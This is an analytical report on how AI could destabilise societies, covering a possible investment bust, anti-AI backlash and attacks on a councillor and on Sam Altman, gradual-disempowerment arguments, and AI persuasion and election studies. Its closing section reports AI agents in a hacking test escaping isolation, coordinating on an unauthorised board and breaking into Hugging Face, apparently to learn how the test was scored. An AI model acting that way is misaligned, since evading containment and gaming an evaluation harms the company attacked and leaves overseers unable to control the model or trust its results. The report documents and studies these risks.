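Investors pay for data centres because they expect AI to earn a great deal. They could lose confidence if a new model disappoints, a rival offers something similar for much less, or interest rates rise. In January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, though the shares recovered within months. Politics can also weaken investors' confidence. South Korea's stock market fell by 5% in May 2026 after a presidential adviser suggested paying citizens a dividend from AI businesses, according to Hindustan Times.

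After a lasting loss of confidence, AI companies would cancel orders, so chipmakers, builders and power suppliers would lose revenue and lay off staff. Companies that had borrowed to build data centres might be unable to repay, and their lenders would be left with chips that lose value quickly. Households that own shares would feel poorer and spend less, so shops and restaurants with no connection to AI would lose customers. If these households cut their annual spending by three cents for every dollar lost, a $10 trillion fall in share values would reduce spending by $300 billion a year, or about 1% of American GDP.

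Accounting can make the AI investment boom look safer than it is. When a cloud company buys chips, the chipmaker records the profit at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Total profits therefore rise while orders are growing. If orders stop, the chipmaker's profits fall immediately, and the buyer still has years of costs to record. American corporate earnings before tax grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in the year to autumn 2026, and Hindustan Times attributes the increase to spending on AI infrastructure. Some of those profits would disappear if the spending stopped, so they are a poor measure of how well companies could survive a bust.

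A bust wouldn't show that AI had failed. British railway shares lost more than half their value in the late 1840s, and the railways went on to transform the country. Investors can be right about a technology and still pay too much for it or expect returns too soon. But a bust might delay advanced AI by making it harder to pay for the next generation of models.

The damage from a bust depends largely on debt. The Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, yet American unemployment rose only from about 4% to a little over 6%, because shareholders bore most of the losses. In 2008, losses on housing fell on banks that had borrowed heavily, credit dried up even for firms unconnected to housing, and unemployment reached 10%. In a study of 17 countries since the nineteenth century, Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found that bubbles financed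 with credit led to deeper recessions and slower recoveries.

The AI boom has features of both. The largest technology companies are very profitable and could write off a great deal of equipment without going bankrupt, while smaller data-centre operators and many AI developers depend on outside money. If the losses stayed with shareholders, the result would probably be a painful but ordinary recession. The bust would become destabilising if it brought down lenders that other businesses rely on and governments could not afford to rescue them. The United States would not start from a strong fiscal position. Hindustan Times reports that its corporate tax receipts had collapsed even during the boom, partly because recent changes let firms deduct more of their investment.

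## Backlash and political violence

Backlash against AI includes every kind of opposition to it, from votes and local bans to violence. Someone who loses work to AI might vote against the government, join a union, picket a data centre, threaten AI's supporters or do nothing. In the United States, the backlash was under way by 2026, before any mass unemployment.

### How a loss becomes political

People usually act politically over a loss only when they see it as an injustice, blame someone for it, and have a target within reach, such as an election, a building or a local official. Whether they turn to violence depends partly on whether they think courts, elections or unions could still help them.

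Much opposition to AI has gathered around data centres, even though job losses could hurt far more people. This may be because opponents of a data centre know whom to oppose and when. A resident who objects to one knows which company wants to build it, which councillor supports it and when the council will vote. A freelance translator whose clients gradually switch to AI loses income, but nobody dismisses her, and each client's decision is small and understandable.

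Hardship alone is a poor predictor of unrest. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village that had lost the textile factory it depended on. They found that the villagers had become resigned rather than rebellious. Although people had far more free time, they borrowed fewer library books, and political organisations lost members. David Snyder and Charles Tilly later compared collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 with prices and industrial output. Hardship did not predict the violence, but government repression and struggles for national power did. National figures can hide local misery, so these findings don't prove that hardship is irrelevant, but they suggest that unemployment figures are not enough to forecast riots.

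Status may matter more than income in political backlash. Noam Gidron and Peter Hall found that people who felt their social standing had fallen were more likely to support the radical right, and that this feeling predicted support better than their material position did. A lawyer or programmer could therefore feel a severe loss of status while still earning more than most people.

### Veilleux-Lepage's framework

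Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, has developed the most detailed account of how AI could lead to political violence. Most research on AI and terrorism examines how terrorists or the police might use the technology. Veilleux-Lepage instead asks how AI might give people reasons for violence, whether or not they use it themselves, and he sorts those reasons into three domains.

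AI may disrupt the economic order by taking people's jobs while a few companies and individuals collect most of the gains. Communities near data centres may face higher electricity prices and pressure on their water supply, although most of the profit goes elsewhere. Workers whose skills a machine can match may also lose the respect those skills brought them.

The second domain, state and institutional power, covers several complaints. Governments may seem unwilling to regulate AI, especially when companies lobby against rules that voters want. Governments also use AI for surveillance, to make decisions about benefits and to choose military targets. Some people believe that AI could wipe out humanity and that no institution will stop it in time. This last grievance is unusual because the harm has not happened, so it depends entirely on people believing forecasts, some of them made by AI executives.

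The third area is social and personal life. Recommendation algorithms may weaken people's ties to family and community, and isolated people are easier for extremists to recruit. AI can also contribute to direct harm. Veilleux-Lepage cites a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after long exchanges with a companion chatbot. He thinks a victim's relatives could turn to violence, though he says there is no indication that anyone did in that case.

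Grievances in one domain can intensify those in another. For example, a clerk might lose her job to AI, apply for unemployment benefit, and have an automated system reject her claim. She could then see the government as part of the same problem, and feel humiliated and alone without a job or colleagues.

Veilleux-Lepage adds two mechanisms that apply to all three domains. The "accountability gap" exists when AI contributes to a serious harm but nobody can identify anyone who decided to cause it. For example, the designers of the clerk's benefits system made their choices months earlier and knew nothing about her. He expects people harmed this way to redirect their anger towards visible targets such as executives, researchers, local officials or data centres. If executives hire bodyguards, attackers may choose less protected people. The "tempo problem" is that AI can cause harm faster than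 legislatures, courts and welfare systems adapt, so people conclude that official channels are closed.

The framework draws heavily on Mauro Lubrano's *Stop the Machines*, a history of anti-technology extremism from the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, to present-day eco-fascists. Lubrano distinguishes material grievances about work and inequality, "ontological" ones about the loss of meaning and human agency, and existential ones about threats to humanity or nature. He finds them mainly among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. Veilleux-Lepage narrows the subject to AI but expects a wider range of attackers, including people with no movement or settled ideology. He also adds the accountability gap. Abrams (2026) goes further in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, claiming that opposition to AI is already becoming a distinct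 worldview that can contribute to violence on its own.

Veilleux-Lepage presents all this as theory. He does not test it on a representative set of cases or predict how much violence there will be, and his examples come mostly from North America and Western Europe. He accepts that hundreds of millions of people share these grievances and only a handful have attacked anyone. He answers that grievance is necessary for such violence but not sufficient. That is reasonable, but it makes the framework hard to refute, because almost everyone has some complaint that fits one of the domains.

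The accountability gap is the most original part of Veilleux-Lepage's argument and also the most doubtful. He notes that people mobilise more readily when they can name a culprit, so the gap might prevent violence by leaving them with nobody to blame. The victims of the two attacks that prompted his article were a councillor who had publicly backed a data centre and the head of a leading AI company, so neither attacker needed a substitute for an unidentifiable decision-maker. A proper test would check whether harms with an obvious culprit lead to more threats than harms without one.

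### Attacks and threats in 2026

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "No data centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were inside, and neither was hurt. A city commission had approved rezoning for a data centre in his district the week before. Wu reported in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician who found ‘No data centers’* that Gibson had spoken in favour of the project and that residents had protested against it for months. No one had been arrested by late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

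Four days after the shooting, a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set fire to a gate. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), a sworn FBI statement, identifies the attacker as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. It alleges that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured. Police reported finding kerosene, incendiary devices and a document about humanity's "impending extinction" that listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

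Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to state and federal charges, including attempted murder. His lawyer said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, and she blamed a mental health crisis (WTOP News, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). She later described his condition as acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026). If she is right, fear of AI may better explain why he chose his target than why he became violent. Prosecutors said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Department of Justice, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

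Threats are much more common than attacks. ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI* summarises a CNN review of more than 100 police investigations connected with data centres over about a year. About 70 of the cases involved alleged threats, intimidation or planned attacks, and hardly any led to violence. In Troy, Illinois, a businessman who called himself a moderate Republican wrote on Facebook that people should start shooting those involved in a proposed data centre. Police arrested him the same day. He said his words had been taken out of context and complained that the mayor and council weren't listening to the public.

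Some of the incidents may have little to do with opposition to AI. In Eagle Mountain, Utah, thousands of construction workers left a data-centre site after someone wrote a bomb threat in a portable toilet, and it happened again a month later. Police found no suspect, according to 世界新聞網's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳*. The writer could have been an opponent of the data centre, a prankster or a worker who wanted time off. Abrams also mentions an alleged plot to attack a sports event at the White House with explosive drones. It is linked to AI because one suspect had reportedly been in contact with a group whose many complaints included data centres' use of water.

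Rumours alone have led to threats. Officials in Tyrone Township, Michigan, received messages calling for them to be dismembered, although no data centre was planned there and the township had a moratorium on them. The trouble began when a video spread online showing officials declining to say whether they had signed secrecy agreements with a developer. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* reports that they had not signed any. In California, callers threatened a builder whose crew was building houses because they thought it was working on a data centre.

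*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, examined the record of anti-AI violence. According to Exame, it classed the two April attacks as terrorism but found no link between the attackers and no coordinated campaign. Neither attack killed anyone.

Two attacks are few compared with earlier campaigns against technology or industry. The Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, carried out 239 significant arsons and bombings between 1995 and 2010, or about 15 a year. In 2020, arsonists attacked about 90 mobile phone masts in Britain, many of them in the false belief that 5G signals spread Covid-19. The British attacks show how fast such violence can grow, so the small number in 2026 is only weak evidence about later years. But two incidents within four days are too few to establish a trend, so Abrams's claim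 that anti-technology violence is accelerating is premature.

### Lawful opposition to data centres

Nearly nine in ten Americans told CNN in September 2026 that they were more concerned than excited about the growing number of data centres, according to ynet. That would be about 240 million adults. Even if opponents of AI carried out both April attacks, there would be fewer than one attacker per 100 million people who share the concern.

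Most opponents make ordinary planning objections about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. The Indianapolis project was in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood polluted by earlier industry, including a lead facility. The developer promised jobs and tax revenue, and offered a noise study and a plan for managing the soil. Residents could reasonably doubt those promises without having any view about AI.

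Lawful methods have also had far more effect than violence. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. On the day of the Indianapolis shooting, Maine's House of Representatives voted to block most data centres until November 2027. By June, Abrams reports, fourteen states were considering moratoriums. This makes it hard to argue that official channels are closed across the country, although they can still look closed to people in one neighbourhood who protest for months and lose the vote.

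Political channels may look closed nationally too. Abrams cites polls in which only 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, and 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology. Such distrust gives people a reason to organise locally, where they can see how an official votes.

Some police forces have begun monitoring lawful opposition to AI. For *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a law enforcement document that shows police scanning social media for posts against AI data centres. This is a poor way to find attackers because there are so few of them. If police screened 240 million people and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, they would have 24,000 innocent suspects. Searching for explicit threats would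 involve far fewer people and would not treat opposition to a data centre as a warning sign.

### The Swing riots

The best quantitative evidence that new machines can cause riots comes from rural England. Farm labourers had long threshed grain by hand in winter, when there was little other work. Threshing machines took much of that work away. Between 1830 and 1832, labourers across the country smashed machines, burned barns and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", the name of an imaginary leader.

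In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to find out which parishes had threshing machines. About 26% of the parishes with machines had riots, compared with about 14% of those without. Farmers might have bought machines in places that were already troubled, so Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to test whether the machines caused riots. Heavy soil suited wheat, which the early machines threshed best, so farmers there had more reason to buy one. Parishes with heavy soil had more riots, which supports a causal effect. This inference holds only if heavy soil did not lead to riots in some other way, for example because wheat farming left more people idle in winter.

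Even so, nearly three quarters of the parishes with machines had no riot. Machines had a weaker effect on unrest where labourers could find other work, and a stronger one where landowners had enclosed common land that poor families used to rely on. This fits the evidence that hardship alone does not lead to unrest.

Unlike today's office workers, the Swing labourers could not vote, and many depended on a few local farmers for work. The threshing machine that replaced them stood in a nearby barn and belonged to someone they knew. An accountant whose firm adopts AI probably has some savings, and breaking her computer would not remove the software. A data centre is more like the threshing machine because people can see and obstruct it, but the neighbours who object to it are usually not the workers it replaces. The study is therefore better evidence that alternative work matters than of how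 often office workers would riot.

### The China shock

When workers can vote, economic loss may change elections instead. Chinese imports rose rapidly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Economists estimate that these imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. That was less than 2% of American employment, but the losses were concentrated in places that made furniture, clothing and similar goods.

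In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi measured how much each area's industries competed with Chinese imports and compared this with changes in voting between 2000 and 2016. American demand could also have driven imports, so they used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the increase that came from China's growing capacity. More exposed areas shifted towards Republicans in presidential elections. In congressional elections, exposed areas with white majorities became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and those where minorities formed the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats became less likely to win in both kinds of area. Autor and his co-authors call the evidence strong but not definitive.

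In a related paper they estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, if import growth had been half as large. A small effect would have been enough, because Donald Trump won each state by less than one percentage point. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen attributed Trump's victories in the same three states to industrial robots. Both findings could be correct, since many causes can each be decisive in an election that close. But neither study shows that economic loss by itself transformed American politics.

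The China shock is a better guide to AI than the Swing riots because it took place in a modern democracy, but the geography of job losses would differ. A closed factory can ruin a whole town, including its shops and tax base. Office workers are spread across large cities with many kinds of employer, so their losses would be less visible to neighbours. Many of those cities also vote so heavily for one party that a small shift would not change who wins. The employment evidence so far points to young people who never get a first job, and they are easier to overlook than a crowd of laid-off factory workers.

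Office workers could also be more powerful than factory workers. They tend to vote more often and give more money to campaigns, and some of them are journalists and lawyers. They can also strike, as Hollywood screenwriters did for 148 days in 2023, winning limits on how studios could use AI. If AI displaced large numbers of professionals, the most likely results would be strikes, lawsuits and pressure on legislators. A few people might still turn to violence, but neither historical study provides a rate of violence that would apply to them.

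### Beliefs about who gains from AI

People's votes may depend on whom they expect AI to hurt, even before they lose anything themselves. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who they believe will win and lose from AI. It used latent class analysis, which groups respondents with similar patterns of answers, and found that a significant part of the public sees AI as a threat that will harm consumers and replace workers' skills instead of complementing them.

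People who held these beliefs were more likely to favor policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. This preference is not irrational, since slower displacement means less unemployment at any one time. But delay postpones the gains from AI and leaves workers no better prepared if the delay ends.

Beliefs about AI also divided voters along existing party lines, and the researchers conclude that politicians could easily exploit them. A survey can't show whether fear of AI leads people to favour delay or people adopt whatever view of AI fits their party. Data centres divide the parties less, and Abrams calls opposition to them a rare area of bipartisan agreement. One explanation is that a nearby data centre raises the same worries about water and electricity for neighbours of both parties, while a question about who gains and loses from AI is closer to older disputes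 about business and regulation.

Age may become another dividing line. In an NBC poll in March 2026, unfavourable views of AI led favourable ones by 44 percentage points among 18- to 34-year-olds, while favourable views led by two points among men over 50. Employment in occupations exposed to AI has also suffered most among the young, but the poll doesn't show that this is why they dislike AI.

### Backlash as danger and as correction

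Political opposition can correct a real failure, because a developer may ignore the noise, pollution or higher electricity prices it imposes on neighbours unless they can make it compensate them or block the project. Abrams argues that moratoriums could relieve some of the pressure behind violence and that governments should answer legitimate complaints with regulation. Veilleux-Lepage reaches a similar conclusion and warns that treating critics of AI as extremists would confirm their belief that nobody will listen.

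Dieter Rucht's comparison of movements against nuclear power found that governments that opened a dialogue and made concessions early avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed opponents faced more radical movements. At Creys-Malville in France in 1977, police killed one protester and wounded more than 100, and some activists later turned to sabotage. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of concessions, because governments are more likely to use force against movements that are already radical. Still, it gives little support to the idea that early repression would keep opposition to AI peaceful.

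The Swing riots show why it is hard to separate dangerous unrest from unrest that helps correct a political system. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia, but the attacks also delayed the spread of threshing machines. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The next year, Parliament passed the Reform Act, which gave more men the vote but still excluded the labourers. The violence may have helped bring about political reform without doing much for the rioters.

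Lawful backlash can also do harm. A moratorium might stop a damaging project or move it to a poorer district whose residents have less time and money to fight it. Voters could also block useful technology because of a false rumour. These are ordinary failures of democratic politics, and a later council or legislature can reverse them. Even a national ban on new data centres would count as disruption rather than destabilisation if legislators adopted it by normal procedures and remained free to repeal it.

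Threats can do more lasting damage to local government than physical attacks, even if nobody carries them out. Scripps News reports that the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan resigned in tears at a public meeting because of threats over a data centre. If fear makes enough officials resign or change their votes, residents on both sides can no longer rely on the council to settle the dispute, which would be destabilising.

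## Weaker checks on power and loss of shared knowledge

A country can become less stable for years without anyone calling it an emergency. Its rulers may come to need fewer people's cooperation, so strikes and refusals to obey become less effective. Its citizens may find it harder to learn what is true, or to believe it when they hear it. Either change would make other mistakes harder to correct.

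### Why rulers need cooperation

In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, but workers went on strike across the country, senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. Kapp controlled the capital but could not govern, because governing depends largely on other people's cooperation.

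Rulers have needed workers to produce goods, taxpayers to pay for the state, officials to apply its rules and soldiers to enforce them, and any of these groups can refuse. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied campaigns to overthrow governments or expel occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They attribute the difference partly to the size of peaceful movements, since large ones are more likely to win over soldiers and officials. The figures may exaggerate the power of peaceful protest, because people may choose it more often where the regime is already weak.

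AI could replace some of these groups much sooner than others. Officials are probably the easiest to replace, and even crude software can remove their judgement from a decision. From 2015, an Australian scheme called Robodebt used a simple income-averaging rule to claim back welfare payments, without many of the checks that staff used to make. The government later agreed to repay about 470,000 debts. Surveillance is also easy to automate. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people full time in a country of 16 million, and much of their work was listening, reading and filing, a lot of which existing language models can do. Soldiers are harder to replace, since even drones need people to build, supply and repair them.

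A government that uses AI in this way still depends on people, but it may need far fewer of them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company did not renew it. Engineers can therefore check the state's power, as officials once did, though this check would weaken if AI took over their work too.

Oil-rich states offer a partial test of what happens when rulers need their citizens less, because their rulers can pay for an army without taxing many people. Michael Ross found that such states tend to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one. A fall in taxes on labour might therefore do less political damage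 where courts, parties and newspapers are already strong.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power and without any sudden jump in capability. Most of the argument's six steps do not require AGI.

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. This is a claim about existing societies and needs no AI.
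2. People influence these systems partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought. This needs no AI either.
3. As AI takes over the work, people lose influence of both kinds. Systems short of AGI could start this process in one office or industry at a time, but only AI that can do nearly everything could complete it.
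4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. Pre-AGI systems are enough for this, such as a recommendation algorithm that keeps people watching videos they later regret.
5. Loss of influence in one system spreads to others, since people can use wealth to gain political power and political power to gain wealth. This already happens without AI.
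6. Humans end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. This needs AGI or something beyond it, in use throughout society.

As the paper acknowledges, the role of human labour in keeping institutions responsive is hard to test because no society has ever functioned without human labour. Oil states come closest, but they still need nurses and police officers.

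The most serious published objection is Davidson's, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people want, or end with a few people holding power rather than nobody. He argues that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They can have AI invest for them, but they still decide what to buy, so they keep their influence over culture. Presidents and company heads would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that if technical alignment is solved, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He had spent only a couple of days on the question, so this number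 is a rough impression.

Kulveit replied that people with formal control often lack real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends the money. An AI system built into a ministry might similarly serve the ministry rather than the minister. Kulveit also argued that shares protect their owners only while the state enforces property rights, and that whoever produces most of a culture shapes what its consumers want. One of his co-authors added that leaders could fail to cooperate because they couldn't agree on how to divide the gains.

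The royal example gives little reason to expect today's leaders to lose power without noticing, because English kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it. Parliament had to win a civil war against Charles I, whom his opponents beheaded in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. But Davidson accepts that markets and competition could disempower most people without anyone planning a coup, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the last few powerful humans would lose control too. That dispute matters a great deal for the long-term future but much less for the years before AGI, because a country whose owners and officials can safely ignore everyone else has already lost its normal way of settling conflicts.

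Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and his co-authors describe feedback that speeds up disempowerment but none that slows it down, as if people would do nothing to stop it. He expects workers to organise and outcomes to vary between countries. The European Union, for example, may absorb job losses better than the United States because it has stronger social protection. But he also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to organise in its defence, so resistance might fail. Workers would also have to resist while employers still needed them.

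People can hand decisions to AI without permanently losing power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may still have effective rights to decide, other options, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a city that lets software plan its bus routes can go back to planning them itself if it still employs someone who knows how.

### The narrow corridor

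In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance between state and society. People live at the mercy of warlords, feuds or oppressive customs if the state is too weak to enforce laws, and under despotism if society is too weak to restrain the state. Liberty survives in the corridor between these conditions, where state and society keep growing stronger in response to each other. When a government gains new powers, citizens organise to control them, and their demands make the government more capable. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place.

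Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier applied this model to AI in a 2025 paper, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. According to a blog essay about the paper, *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, they think AGI will probably push societies out of the corridor on one side or the other. A government could monitor every payment and conversation and stop dissent before it spread. Or companies, criminals and wealthy individuals could gain abilities that governments can't match. The essay calls China's social credit system a rudimentary version of the despotic outcome, but this overstates the system, which is mostly a patchwork of blacklists and company records.

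A country could have both problems at once. Its police might be able to read every citizen's messages while foreign hackers shut down its hospitals, because surveillance of citizens does little to stop hackers abroad.

The model's main weakness is that nobody has a unit for measuring the power of a state or a society. Nobody can use it to calculate how wide the corridor is or how close a country is to the edge, and almost any outcome fits it in hindsight. It is more useful for raising practical questions, such as whether courts and journalists acquire anything comparable when a police force acquires a tool that can search a million messages. Unlike the gradual disempowerment argument, the model readily allows for AI to strengthen society, for example by helping a small newspaper search a million leaked documents. Bullock, Hammond and Krier want privacy technology, transparent algorithms and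 a right to appeal to a human, all of which would help citizens keep up with the state.

### False beliefs, distrust and separate facts

Citizens can restrain a government only if they can find out what it is doing. AI could make this harder in three ways that people often treat as one. Suppose a laboratory finds lead in a town's water. If someone circulates a fake report that the water is safe, residents may believe it. If residents have seen so many fakes that they dismiss the laboratory's report, they will drink the water even though nobody has lied to them about it. Residents could also lose a shared set of facts even if everything they believe is true. One who follows health news might read about the lead, while her neighbour's personalised summary covers only the cost of new pipes. They would come to the council meeting prepared to discuss different subjects.

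A remedy for one of these harms can make another worse. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested common measures against misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that they made people more sceptical of true information as well as false. Politicians can exploit such scepticism. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain support by dismissing true reports of a scandal as misinformation. This worked for written reports but mostly failed when there was video, though that may change as fakes improve.

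### What AI persuasion can do

The strongest evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), published in June with a follow-up survey added later. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic.

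| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI shifted opinion by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. The human debaters had chosen the topics themselves and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they did not improve significantly.

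Volume seems to explain most of AI's advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants could hardly tell which partners were accurate. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

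In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But the effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

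### Why elections have changed so little

Reviewers found little sign that AI fakes disrupted the 2024 elections, though many people had expected them to. CTech reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute identified only 27 AI disinformation campaigns across the British, French and European Parliament elections. They found no evidence of a significant effect on the results, because the material mostly reached small groups who already agreed with it. Two reviews of the 2024 elections by one group of researchers, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* and Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, explain the small effect by noting that changing many people's minds is hard, reaching the right people is also hard, and tailoring messages to individuals helps less than campaigns hope. Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* adds that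 AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute.

Hungary's 2026 election was a harder test because the governing party, Fidesz, used AI-generated content on a scale no other EU country had experienced. Its videos showed the horrors of war and portrayed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Ukraine and the European Commission. Fidesz lost the election. In *Hungary's 2026 Election*, Krekó, Demény and colleagues report a survey in which 90% of Hungarians considered such tools completely unacceptable in politics. They also attribute the defeat to a more trusted challenger, independent media and early warnings about manipulation. But Fidesz might have lost by more without the videos. In the same survey, 52% of people who had encountered deepfakes said they had been unsure whether a video was real, and 37% said they had believed a fake. The campaign may therefore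 have left voters less sure of what was real, even though Fidesz lost.

Other cases are less reassuring. Krekó and colleagues think fake audio recordings may have shifted votes to the winning party in Slovakia's last parliamentary election. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as ordinary political content, according to Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), although the election was still fundamentally fair. Engagement is a poor measure of persuasion, because people also comment on posts to mock them. The Munich Security Conference judged AI's effect in 2024 negligible but warned that greater disruption was coming.

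These findings are compatible with the persuasion experiments, partly because they concern different things. Election researchers have mostly counted fake images, recordings and videos that people scroll past, while Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to spend a quarter of an hour in conversation. Suppose a campaign persuaded 2% of voters to have such a conversation just before polling day, and one in twenty of them switched sides. That would move 0.1% of the vote and change the margin by 0.2 percentage points, which is nearly Donald Trump's margin in Michigan in 2016 but would be too small to notice in most elections. If the conversations took place months earlier and the effect on votes faded as fast as the effect on opinions, only about 0.03 points would remain. Rival campaigns could also use the same tools and cancel out much of the remaining effect.

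A company whose chatbot people already use would have much less trouble reaching them. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some of them talk about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government that controlled those developers, or depended on them, would have a means of persuasion that no opposition party could match. Small effects that fade within months could also add up if people had a new conversation every day, though nobody has tested this.

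### How AI could improve public knowledge

The same ability can correct errors. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI system that responded to the evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. AI could also help people who disagree find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues built a system that drafts a joint statement from a group's conflicting opinions and revises it after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their groups became less divided.

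However, Costello and other researchers later showed that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories. The outcome depends on what developers and users instruct it to do and on whether its claims are accurate. In the debates about British policy, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less so. The fair comparison is with the advertisements, speeches and social media posts that people would otherwise have seen, which are often misleading too. If accurate systems became the usual source of political information, as on Forethought's "epistemics first" path, and people trusted them, voters could be better informed than they are now.

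### Breaches by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in its *Brief independent investigation* that August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to work out how the test was scored.

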